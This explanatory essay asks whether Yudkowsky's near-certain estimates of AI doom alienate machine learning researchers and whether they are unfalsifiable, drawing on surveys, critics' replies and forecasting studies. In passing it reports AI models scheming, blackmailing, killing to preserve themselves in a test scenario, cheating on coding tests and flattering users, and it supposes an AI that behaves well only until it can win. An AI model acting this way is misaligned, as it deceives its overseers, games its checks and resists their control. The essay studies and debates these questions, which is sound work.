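Eight of the ten experts in the bottom row did not change their views at all, and two people are too few to show that experts tend to reject MIRI's position. People counted as experts if they rated their own familiarity with the arguments at the highest level, so a machine learning researcher new to the subject would have been near the top of the table. People who know the arguments well also have less to learn from hearing them again. The counterarguments may have mattered too, since Kestin had asked whether training on human data might make language models easier to align.

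This is some evidence that a grim message doesn't always backfire with newcomers. The evidence is limited because the audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, there was no control group, the speaker was one of the two people who ran the study, and the table includes only people who stayed to answer the second survey. Kestin and Soares measured agreement, confidence, and support for making the risk a global priority, but did not ask whether anyone wanted to work on alignment.

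Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a more relevant group. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four texts and rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading it. Three texts were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay describes a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

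Field reported only minor shifts in opinion and no clear effect from the reading, but with about 28 people per text, only a large effect would have been detectable. MIRI wrote none of the texts, which differed in author, age, style and subject as well as in how alarming they were.

The answers respondents gave before the reading are more informative. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth agreed with both statements. Those researchers might well reject a 99% estimate of doom and still be willing to discuss, or even do, safety research.

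### The missing experiment

To test whether near-certainty itself puts researchers off, an experiment would have to vary only the stated probability of doom. The participants could be researchers who have recently published at the main machine learning conferences and do not already work on alignment. Each would read one of three versions of a short essay about how developers might lose control of a powerful AI system.

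| Version of the essay | Mentions extinction? | Probability given |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | No | None |
| Moderate | Yes | 10% |
| Near-certain | Yes | 95% |

Comparing the technical and moderate versions would show the effect of introducing extinction, which is roughly what Hobbhahn noticed, and comparing the moderate and near-certain versions would show the effect of near-certainty. The essay could truthfully attribute the probability to an unnamed specialist, because real specialists hold both views. Leaving out the name would keep people's opinions of Yudkowsky from affecting the result.

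Half of the readers in each group could also get a paragraph describing an open research problem related to their own work. If the 95% figure discouraged only the readers who didn't get this paragraph, having nothing to do would explain their discouragement better than the number would.

The experimenters should measure each kind of engagement separately:

- **Listening:** whether people choose to read a longer version of the argument.
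- **Answering:** whether they write a reply that addresses its reasoning.
- **Agreeing:** how their own probability changes.
- **Working on alignment:** whether they start a relevant project within the next six months.

The last measure would need far more people than any of these studies had. Among the researchers who answered Gates's follow-up, 15% had done something new in their work. If the same share of the moderate version's readers did so, and the near-certain version halved this to 7.5%, the experimenters would need about 280 people in each group, ten times as many as Field had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Three groups would require 840 people, or about 8,400 invitations if one in ten responded.

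Ratings are much easier to study. If they varied as much as those in Gates and Burns's study, about 75 people per group would be enough to detect a half-point difference on the seven-point scale. A small first experiment could therefore test whether researchers dislike a 95% estimate, but not whether the estimate changes what they work on.

Many researchers have already heard of Yudkowsky's views, so one more essay may have little effect on them. The experimenters would need to ask participants whether they knew his views beforehand, preferably after the reading so that the question didn't reveal the study's purpose, and report the results separately for those who didn't.

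## What have prominent machine learning researchers said about near-certain doom?

Several well-known researchers have responded publicly to predictions of AI doom, and a few have argued with Yudkowsky directly. Their statements show whether they objected to the probability, the tone, the proposed policies or the people issuing the warning. The statements are much weaker evidence of how near-certain estimates affected anyone's willingness to engage. None of those below responds to the Dignity post itself, and many respond to people whose estimates are far lower than Yudkowsky's.

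People who speak publicly are also not a representative sample of the field. Yann LeCun, the most outspoken critic, told TIME in *Yann LeCun* that he could stay silent but it was "not so much my style". By contrast, Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, said in a June 2023 VentureBeat interview, *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges hero scientist narrative*, that he doesn't usually tell people how he sees the risk because he is only one individual. Any researcher who found the Dignity post absurd and went back to work, or quietly changed projects because of it, left no record.

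### LeCun's dispute with Yudkowsky

LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two other pioneers of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). In spring 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thought LeCun was arguing in bad faith, reproduced the conversation in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023).

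LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaring teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun, as a lead employee at Facebook, had himself contributed to many cases of teenage depression. LeCun also compared advanced AI to corporations, which people keep under control with laws. Yudkowsky doubted that Meta's employees combined were more brilliant in every way than the mathematician John von Neumann. If they aren't, a company is a poor comparison for a superintelligence.

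LeCun wrote around the same time that AI systems would dominate people only if somebody specifically designed them to, and that "we will obviously design them to not do so". But Yudkowsky's argument is that developers don't know how to choose such a system's goals, so LeCun was assuming the point in dispute. LeCun also thought that if nobody could make powerful systems safe, the worst outcome would be that nobody deployed them. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought the main disagreement was over how much warning people would get and how reliably companies like Meta would stop. In the Dignity post, Yudkowsky had imagined DeepMind's managers getting a warning and finding reasons to carry on.

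LeCun did answer the argument, but only briefly. He called a "hard takeoff", in which AI very quickly goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, "utterly impossible". In other posts he argued that intelligence alone gives a system neither the desire nor the ability to take over. He also had a rough plan for building AGI safely, and one of his defenders said he saw AI safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft or cars safe.

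A lower estimate would probably not have won LeCun over. He has also clashed with Hinton and Bengio, whose estimates are far below 99%, and has called existential fears about AI "preposterous" and akin to an "apocalyptic cult". In April 2024 he put the probability of doom below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity, so even an estimate of 20% is more than 2,000 times his.

LeCun also dislikes the proposed remedies. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" and complained that people who want to lock up AI systems for security reasons make that danger worse.

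LeCun has also argued that doom predictions produce fatalism. He wrote that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate", according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. He accepted that fear can help people focus on solutions, but thought the opposite was happening. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, said he sometimes heard from people so sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. He had heard of others who weren't saving because they expected AI to bring abundance.

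Both men were responding to messages from a PauseAI chat group, where people described months of grief and trouble sleeping. The messages are evidence of distress, but these people had joined a campaign group rather than given up, and nothing suggests they were machine learning researchers.

In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said they were depressing some high school students. He also told people to ignore the heads of AI companies, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". That motive can't explain MIRI's warnings, since MIRI has no AI product to sell. LeCun also has a commercial interest. By May 2026 he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is trying to build AI that reasons better than existing models and stands to gain if today's leading models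 have serious limits.

Some people wondered whether criticism had made LeCun more hostile. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online forum discussion, a psychologist thought he had refused to change his position despite plenty of sceptical feedback. Commenters on Mowshowitz's post disagreed about how LeCun would respond to more pressure. One thought he would reason more carefully if he came to respect his opponents' status, and another thought he would just find cleverer ways to reject their arguments. These are guesses about one person, and none of the commenters claimed to know his reasons.

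### Ng and Cho on the cost of talking about extinction

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and teaches at Stanford, shares many of LeCun's objections. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, both opposed a proposed six-month moratorium on AI development, a far milder demand than the indefinite halt Yudkowsky wanted. In an October 2023 interview, Ng said talk of an existential threat was vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

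In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch, Andrew Ng described asking people worried about extinction how it could happen. Some mentioned bioweapons made with AI. Others thought an AI system might drive humans extinct inadvertently, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague" and thought they came down to "it could happen", which he could not disprove.

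That claim is much weaker than Yudkowsky's. *AGI Ruin* gives reasons to expect extinction as the normal result of building powerful AI with existing methods, so a critic could find a gap in its reasoning without proving that extinction is impossible. Ng didn't name the people he spoke to, and he may never have heard that version of the argument.

He accepted that many worried people were sincere, but suggested that others had financial motives, including nonprofits raising money to fight "phantoms that they've conjured". He also objected to proposals to license large AI models and thought licensing would hold back open-source developers.

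Ng made one of the most direct claims that talk of extinction drives people away from AI. He had heard from Kira Learning, an education company backed by his own investment fund, that some high school students were apprehensive about AI because it might lead to extinction and they didn't want to be part of that. He gave no numbers, and it is unclear what such students would do later. Not wanting to contribute to extinction is a good reason to avoid building more powerful AI, but it could also be a reason to work on alignment.

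Cho, who did early work on translation with neural networks and studied under Bengio, was less dismissive of the danger. He told VentureBeat that rogue AI could of course be dangerous, as could nuclear weapons and climate change. But he said discussion of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He had read the transcript of a US Senate hearing on AI and found no proposals for dealing with present harms or encouraging present benefits.

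He considered the probabilities partly subjective and didn't object to people having different ones. He was more bothered by the media treating individual scientists as heroes, and by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds work on existential risk. He saw a "savior complex" in people who wanted to rescue everyone from an inevitable doom that only they could see. The interview never mentions Yudkowsky or MIRI, although that description sounds like Yudkowsky. It does name Hinton and Bengio, who had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction.

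Cho also said he shows his students and junior colleagues work with "small but tangible benefits". He spent half his time on drug design at the biotechnology company Genentech. His example could steer students away from alignment, but he didn't say that warnings of doom had changed what he worked on or what he encouraged younger researchers to do.

### Two people who answered the argument

George Hotz, a programmer rather than an academic researcher, debated Yudkowsky in August 2023. Writing as geohot (2023) in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he was pleased that they had found "an empirical point of disagreement". They disagreed about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent AI systems could find a way to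 cooperate, and Hotz thought they couldn't.

Hotz thought the main question was whether advanced AI would resemble a formal system, which another AI might be able to check for trustworthiness, or remain a mass of inscrutable numbers. The answer affects whether several AI systems could trust one another enough to act together against people. Hotz expected the numbers to stay inscrutable forever and thought this was good, whereas MIRI considers it a large part of the danger.

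The most detailed reply came from Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%. He wrote *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) after watching Yudkowsky's Bankless interview, and went through his claims in order. Pope had seen complaints that optimists rarely dealt with the pessimists' specific arguments, and he cited the economist Robin Hanson's explanation. Hanson had noticed that small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own language, which sceptical outsiders usually don't bother to learn, so they attack the conclusion as implausible.

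Much of the disagreement is about Yudkowsky's comparison of AI training to human evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting other things, such as ice cream, which didn't exist when human tastes evolved. He argues that training could similarly produce an AI that behaves as its makers want at first but has different goals. Pope replied that evolution could shape people's values only indirectly, through their learning processes and sense of reward. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have rewarded them for wanting it. Gradient descent, he argued, acts directly on an AI's reasoning and values, and the AI will probably have learned what human values are during training.

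Pope thought the ice cream example had an ordinary explanation. People eat ice cream, their brains reward them for it, and they become more likely to eat it again. For alignment, he drew the lesson "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admitted that this would not be easy, because developers often use learned systems to assign rewards and don't know exactly what those systems reward. That is a large concession, since rewarding an AI for appearing to behave well is close to the failure Yudkowsky described in the Dignity post.

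Yudkowsky and Pope also disagreed about how alien an AI would be. Yudkowsky pictured the space of possible minds as an enormous sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny part of it. Pope thought the minds developers could build in the near future would be much more alike, because few learning methods work well and most training data comes from human text. He pointed out that researchers had trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters in a network with nearly 30 million. This supports his claim that similar training gives similar results, though two systems could represent images in much the same way and still have different goals.

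Part of Pope's case, like Karnofsky's, has dated because developers now use more reinforcement learning than they did in early 2023.

Pope also disputed Yudkowsky's argument in the Dignity post that mistakes about a new kind of engineering usually make the task harder than expected. Pope thought that if Yudkowsky was wrong about how hard alignment was, it should turn out to be easier than Yudkowsky believed. This is a reasonable reply to someone who puts the chance of doom near 99%, because an estimate that high can be only slightly too low.

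Pope objected to Yudkowsky's reasoning and probability estimate rather than to his tone or character, so a near-certain claim can draw a long, careful answer. But Pope already worked on alignment and knew the language Hanson was talking about. One grateful reader asked for similar posts from people with machine learning backgrounds who weren't already part of the safety community.

### Working on the danger without the certainty

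Other researchers take the danger seriously without accepting Yudkowsky's estimate. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. In a 2023 Facebook discussion, LeCun told him that neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson pointed out that Hinton had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, and had not said it was very unlikely. He also quoted Bengio's written warning that nobody could be absolutely certain powerful AI tools would never be catastrophic.

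LeCun replied that someone, apparently Bengio, was worried about catastrophic disruption of political, economic and environmental systems, and probably not about a "Yuddite-style" takeoff. By making Yudkowsky's scenario the test of serious concern, LeCun could treat Bengio as closer to his own side.

Bengio's and Hinton's published estimates support a different conclusion. The table also includes researchers who specialise in alignment or campaign on AI risk, and its figures don't all refer to the same event.

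| Researcher | Date | Probability of doom | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | Less likely than extinction by asteroid |
| Pope | 2023 | About 5% | |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
| Hinton | June 2024 | 10–20% | Above 50% before allowing for other people's views |
| Bengio | July 2023 | 20% | |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI | July 2023 | 10–90% | |
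| David Krueger | Undated | 75% | |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | December 2023 | Above 80% | Up from about 20% two years earlier |
| David Duvenaud, University of Toronto | April 2025 | 85% | |
| Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | April 2025 | Above 90% | |

In log odds, Bengio's 20% is closer to Yudkowsky's view than to LeCun's, since it is about 9 bits from an estimate of 99% and at least 11 bits from LeCun's figure. Hinton has two figures because he lowers his own estimate out of respect for people who disagree with him, including colleagues he has known for decades.

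Bengio has changed his own work the most. According to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million to build "non-agentic" AI, which doesn't act on goals of its own. That October he warned that extremely intelligent machines could threaten humanity's existence within a decade.

Unlike Yudkowsky, who claims to know roughly how things will end, Bengio argues that developers should not take such a risk because nobody knows. In *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs Are Playing Dice*, he also said that building machines that are superior to people and have their own wants should be a crime, as human cloning is. A researcher can therefore reject near-certainty and still support something close to MIRI's policy.

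It is hard to say whether MIRI had any part in this. Hinton and Bengio began warning publicly in 2023, a year after the Dignity post but also around the release of GPT-4, a much more capable language model than its predecessors. Neither credited or blamed Yudkowsky in these statements.

### Reactions to the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave researchers a single, recent statement of the case for near-certain doom to respond to. But most reviewers in the general press were journalists and critics, so their reviews are little evidence of what machine learning researchers think.

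Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who founded a machine learning company, reviewed the book for *The Times Literary Supplement*. He found it thoughtful and entertaining but "deeply flawed". He accepted that there was a danger but not that doom was certain, and wrote that things were worrying, though "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest".

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work with AI, were more hostile. In an essay, they complained that the book offered almost no empirical evidence, and like Pope, they rejected the comparison with evolution. They argued that evolution can change only DNA, whereas gradient descent can adjust an entire network. One reader replied that developers have much less control than this suggests, since in practice they choose a simple measure of error, apply a standard rule for adjusting the network and see what works. Mechanize's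 founders have a commercial reason to want AI development to continue.

Some readers thought the essay sounded angry. One of them blamed Yudkowsky and Soares, saying they had treated people who disagreed with contempt, even those trying to help. If that is right, their tone annoyed the critics but didn't stop them from answering the argument. Another reader, who was fairly convinced by the case for doom, wished the essay had addressed the strongest version of it and not just the one in the book. But starting with the book was reasonable, since Yudkowsky and Soares had written it to make their case to the world.

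## Is a near-certain estimate unfalsifiable?

Mechanize's founders complained about missing evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and also called the theory behind the book "functionally unfalsifiable". A claim is unfalsifiable if no observation available before the predicted event could count against it. If that is true of Yudkowsky's theory, a machine learning researcher who doubts it can't run an experiment or wait for a result that would test it.

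Critics who call a near-certain estimate of AI doom unfalsifiable can mean several things. Some mean that people can check a prediction of extinction only once, when it is too late. Others mean that the theory behind the estimate predicts nothing about today's AI systems, or that the people who hold it would treat any news as bad news. The first objection applies to every prediction of extinction, whether or not the others do.

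### A test that comes too late

The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book would be false if somebody built a superintelligent AI with present methods and people survived. But if the claim is true, nobody will be left to confirm it, and if governments halt development, as MIRI wants, nobody will find out either way.

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk in advance, whether it is 5% or near certainty. In the Mechanize essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that it would be unreasonable to demand that pessimists point to an existing unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

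Scientists can also estimate the chance of a catastrophe that nobody has seen. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. So the useful question about AI is whether the theory predicts anything about the weaker systems that already exist.

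### How evidence moves a 95% estimate

Suppose someone is 95% confident in a pessimistic theory under which AI kills everyone, and gives the other 5% to a rival theory under which it doesn't. The odds are 19 to 1 in favor of the pessimistic theory. If they then observe something half as likely under the pessimistic theory as under its rival, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, halves those odds. Each further observation of the same strength halves them again if the observations are independent, meaning that under either theory one result doesn't make another more likely.

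| Observations so far | Odds of the pessimistic theory | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 4.75 to 1 | 82.6% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 1 | 70.4% |
| 4 | 1.2 to 1 | 54.3% |
| 5 | 0.6 to 1 | 37.3% |

Five modest pieces of good news therefore lower a near-certain estimate to below 50%, and seven do the same for an estimate of 99%. Only an estimate of exactly 100% could never be lowered by evidence. The 0% chance of survival in the "Death with Dignity" post would imply such an estimate if taken literally, but the figure was colloquial.

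If both theories give an observation the same chance, the odds stay at 19 to 1 no matter how many such observations we make. The same is true for someone who started at 5%: their odds don't change either. A low estimate can be just as untestable as a high one, because evidence can change either only if the competing theories predict different things.

The requirement of independence is easy to overlook. A million friendly conversations with one chatbot provide far less evidence than a million independent observations, because they all depend on how its developers trained it.

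### What does the theory predict about today's systems?

Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning should make testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They found hardly any in the book. The chapter with the book's main argument for misalignment includes a roughly 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but in their view effectively no empirical research.

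The closest thing to an empirical case was in the book's online appendix. Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of behaviour there:

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, schemed, resorted to blackmail and wrote computer worms.
- Several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
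- Grok, xAI's chatbot, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares thought this was what one would expect if AI systems had "alien drives" that mostly but not entirely matched being helpful. They contrasted this view with the theory that it is easy to make AI systems nice.

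Barnett and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. They argued that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all human behaviours, so the incidents fit a theory of "human drives" better. They also pointed out that such incidents are rare, and that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. They wrote this in November 2025, so their argument doesn't cover anything AI agents have done since.

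This argument is in tension with itself, because if the six incidents favour human drives over alien ones, then the two theories predict different things about existing systems and the pessimistic theory is testable. Barnett and colleagues may mean that the theory failed such tests and its authors then reinterpreted it. That would be a serious fault in how people defend the theory, but not in the theory itself.

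The incidents are also weaker evidence than either side suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares can cite the cheating on coding tasks as a case of training producing something its developers didn't intend. Their critics can say that people cheat too, or that a model will learn to cheat if its training rewards code for passing tests. Cheating is fairly likely under both theories, so seeing it should hardly change anyone's estimate.

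One reader of the essay thought the argument over "alien" preferences was a distraction. Drives don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be a disaster. Barnett and colleagues come close to this view when they say that superintelligent AI would be acceptable if it were morally similar to people. The more useful test is whether a system still does what its makers want when it has new powers and nobody is correcting it.

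#### Why Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour

Most conversations with chatbots are friendly, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence that the models are safe, because developers trained them until they talked that way. Safe models and models with dangerous goals would both sound friendly after such training.

Barnett and colleagues replied that you could explain away anyone's behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the second idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

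The comparison is less damaging than it looks. The cookies are almost no evidence that the coworker is harmless, because a poisoner would bring them too. People dismiss the suspicion because they have long experience of coworkers, hardly any of whom are murderers. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI, and the two sides disagree about what to assume before looking at the evidence. Still, the example shows that the mere possibility of a hidden motive is no reason to believe in one. Yudkowsky and Soares need their theory of training to supply that reason.

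They also argue that evidence from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, because engineers can test an AI and correct their mistakes before it is able to kill everyone, but afterwards their methods have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such an abrupt change. They compare AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but can't take over the world, and expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and fix problems. They say language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI repeatedly released them, found faults and patched them.

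A gradual transition would help engineers only if the faults they could find in the middle stage were the ones that mattered later. An AI that behaved well because it couldn't yet win a conflict would show them no fault to fix. The disagreement is about how far test results generalise, which machine learning researchers study all the time. They could train a model to behave well under supervision, give it new tools and less supervision, and measure how its behaviour changes. No such result would settle what a superintelligence would do, but a long series of good results across increasingly capable models should be some evidence that it would behave well.

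#### Replies from the pessimists' defenders

MIRI does not appear to have published a direct reply to the essay, but the argument over falsifiability is older. One defender had already argued online that people worried about AGI made many predictions that most of the public did not, such as that AGI was possible within their lifetimes and that it would act as an agent and not just as a tool. The defender said these predictions were untestable only against those of critics who expected the same kind of AGI but thought it would be harmless, and that such critics could not test their own theory against the pessimists' either.

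Another commenter objected to this definition, arguing that looking up could refute a theory that the sky is green, or a theory that it isn't, but nothing could refute a theory that it might or might not be green, whatever rival theory it is compared with. The objection is right about the usual meaning of "unfalsifiable". The defender's point still matters when choosing between two theories, because a critic who also expects capable, agentic AI and makes no other predictions can't count the pessimists' lack of evidence as support for the critic's own view.

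A commenter on *MIRI 2024 communications strategy* responded to the argument that one can know how something ends without knowing how it gets there. A climate forecast for 2100 can leave out tomorrow's weather, but it almost always comes with predictions for 2040 and 2070, and people would be suspicious if it didn't. By the same standard, MIRI should be able to say something distinctive about the systems that come between today's and superintelligence, though it doesn't have to predict next month's chatbot.

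Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. His title suggests a milder criticism than unfalsifiability, because an unsettled question can still be answerable.

### Do pessimists treat all news as bad?

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of never letting evidence count against them. According to the essay, they did not foresee today's language models or how easy it would be to make systems this capable behave in a friendly way, then claimed that their theories had always allowed for both.

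Probability theory gives a way to check whether an estimate is unfalsifiable. Suppose a pessimist at 95% thinks there is a 60% chance that next year's models will misbehave more often than this year's. If that result would raise their estimate to 97%, the opposite result has to lower it to 92%, because the possible estimates, weighted by how likely they are, must average 95%. A pessimist breaks this rule by saying that more misbehaviour confirms the danger and that less misbehaviour only shows that the models are hiding it.

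The rule allows good and bad news to have different weights, so Yudkowsky and Soares can treat a blackmail attempt as significant and a friendly chat as almost meaningless without contradicting themselves. But they have counted six kinds of incident as evidence for their view, so they would also have to count a long period without such incidents as evidence against it.

Their past estimates show that they don't treat all news as bad. Soares became more hopeful after the Puerto Rico conference, and MIRI was slightly more hopeful by 2024. But in both cases the good news was about people, not about how an AI system behaved. Yudkowsky also allowed for a "miracle", but a researcher can't tell from that word what to look for.

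Yudkowsky or Soares could answer the complaint properly by listing in advance results from existing kinds of systems that would lower their estimates to even odds. Neither appears to have published such a list. Without one, people can interpret the same years very differently, as Sabien and Dalrymple did.

### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

When people can't test a theory directly, they may ask how often its author has been right before. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that newcomers were deferring too much to Yudkowsky after "Death with Dignity". In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he gave six examples of what he considered Yudkowsky's overconfidence or failure to admit it.

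The two clearest examples are predictions with dates. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He expected it to cause human extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed people, sometime between 2005 and 2020 and probably around 2008 or 2010.

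Garfinkel's third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a small team having some deep insights, working in a basement for a while, and producing an AI that could reprogram itself and quickly become far more intelligent. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, both of which have turned out to be central to progress in AI. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to build AI from hand-written knowledge. Garfinkel calls Cyc a clear dead end.

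The remaining examples depend more on Garfinkel's own judgement. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had important gaps, and that a later argument from the mathematics of rational choice proved much less than Yudkowsky believed. He also thought Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

These examples partly count against the charge of unfalsifiability, since Yudkowsky gave dates and was wrong. They don't test whether a superintelligent AI would kill people, but they weaken the case for accepting a 99% estimate on his authority, especially as the nanotechnology forecast was also a confident prediction of near-term doom from a new technology.

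But nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Garfinkel admitted that he had picked bad predictions, that a fuller survey would look better, and that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something in the post. He also wrote that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and that his arguments are well worth reading. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still called extremely high.

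One critic of the post thought that doing original work inevitably produces a mixed record, and that most people without one had never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but preferred to correct for this and still give Yudkowsky's broader view a lot of weight. Another reader replied that the number affects what people should work on. If doom from AI is 99.99% likely, preventing an engineered pandemic saves humanity in only one future out of 10,000, but if doom is less than 50% likely, that work matters in more than half of futures.

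### Can anyone justify the number?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody has a good basis for a probability of extinction from AI, high or low. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there are no similar events from which to estimate the risk from AI. There is also no reliable model for calculating it, unlike for asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

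They point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median AI expert there put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events like elections and wars, was 0.38%. The AI experts' 75th percentile was 12%, so an estimate of 95% would have been far outside the normal range. But if all the forecasts are guesses, their average can't show that the 95% estimate is wrong.

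The best forecaster is also hard to identify from track records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is equally good except that they never give a probability below 1%. One would need something like a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of telling them apart by a standard scoring rule, so it is nearly impossible to catch someone who exaggerates very small risks.

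Overconfidence is much easier to detect in someone who makes many near-certain forecasts than in someone who makes one. If a forecaster gives 95% to each of five unrelated events and three of them don't happen, either the forecaster is overconfident or the result is one that should occur only about 0.1% of the time. Yudkowsky's critics could therefore learn a lot from a few dozen of his confident short-term predictions, if he made them. They would still have to decide whether skill at predicting ordinary events extends to predicting extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does.

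They concluded that governments shouldn't use such numbers to justify restricting AI development. One reader answered that the same uncertainty meant they couldn't be confident that restrictions were unnecessary. Another said that people can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but that AI has no clear case of "no precautions", because AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. The same problem affects Yudkowsky's estimate. If humanity survived after a large safety effort, he could say that the world had left the course he was describing, unless he had specified beforehand what would count as leaving it.

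By May 2026, estimates still had little empirical basis, as Lohn (2026) found in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He accepted that expert guesses might be the best evidence available, but recommended that policymakers supplement a single probability with other ways of expressing uncertainty.

### What would change forecasters' minds?

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied what evidence might settle the argument. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The institute asked both groups to look for "cruxes", meaning questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would most change their estimates.

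The two groups barely converged. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six people in the worried group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. MIRI was likewise reassured a year later by how people had responded.

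Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, and its absence would reassure the worried group. On average, though, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

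That is a small effect, but it shows that people on both sides could name in advance evidence that would change their estimates. To illustrate how informative the better questions are, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring result at 20%. That result would lower the forecaster's risk estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. This means the result is about five times less likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Someone at 95% who accepted that ratio would drop to about 79% after seeing the result.

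In one way, the sceptics' median estimate of 0.12% is harder to move than a near-certain estimate of 95%. Raising the sceptics' median to even odds would take ten independent observations, each twice as likely if the pessimistic theory is true as if it is false. Only five equally strong observations against the theory would bring the 95% estimate down to even odds.

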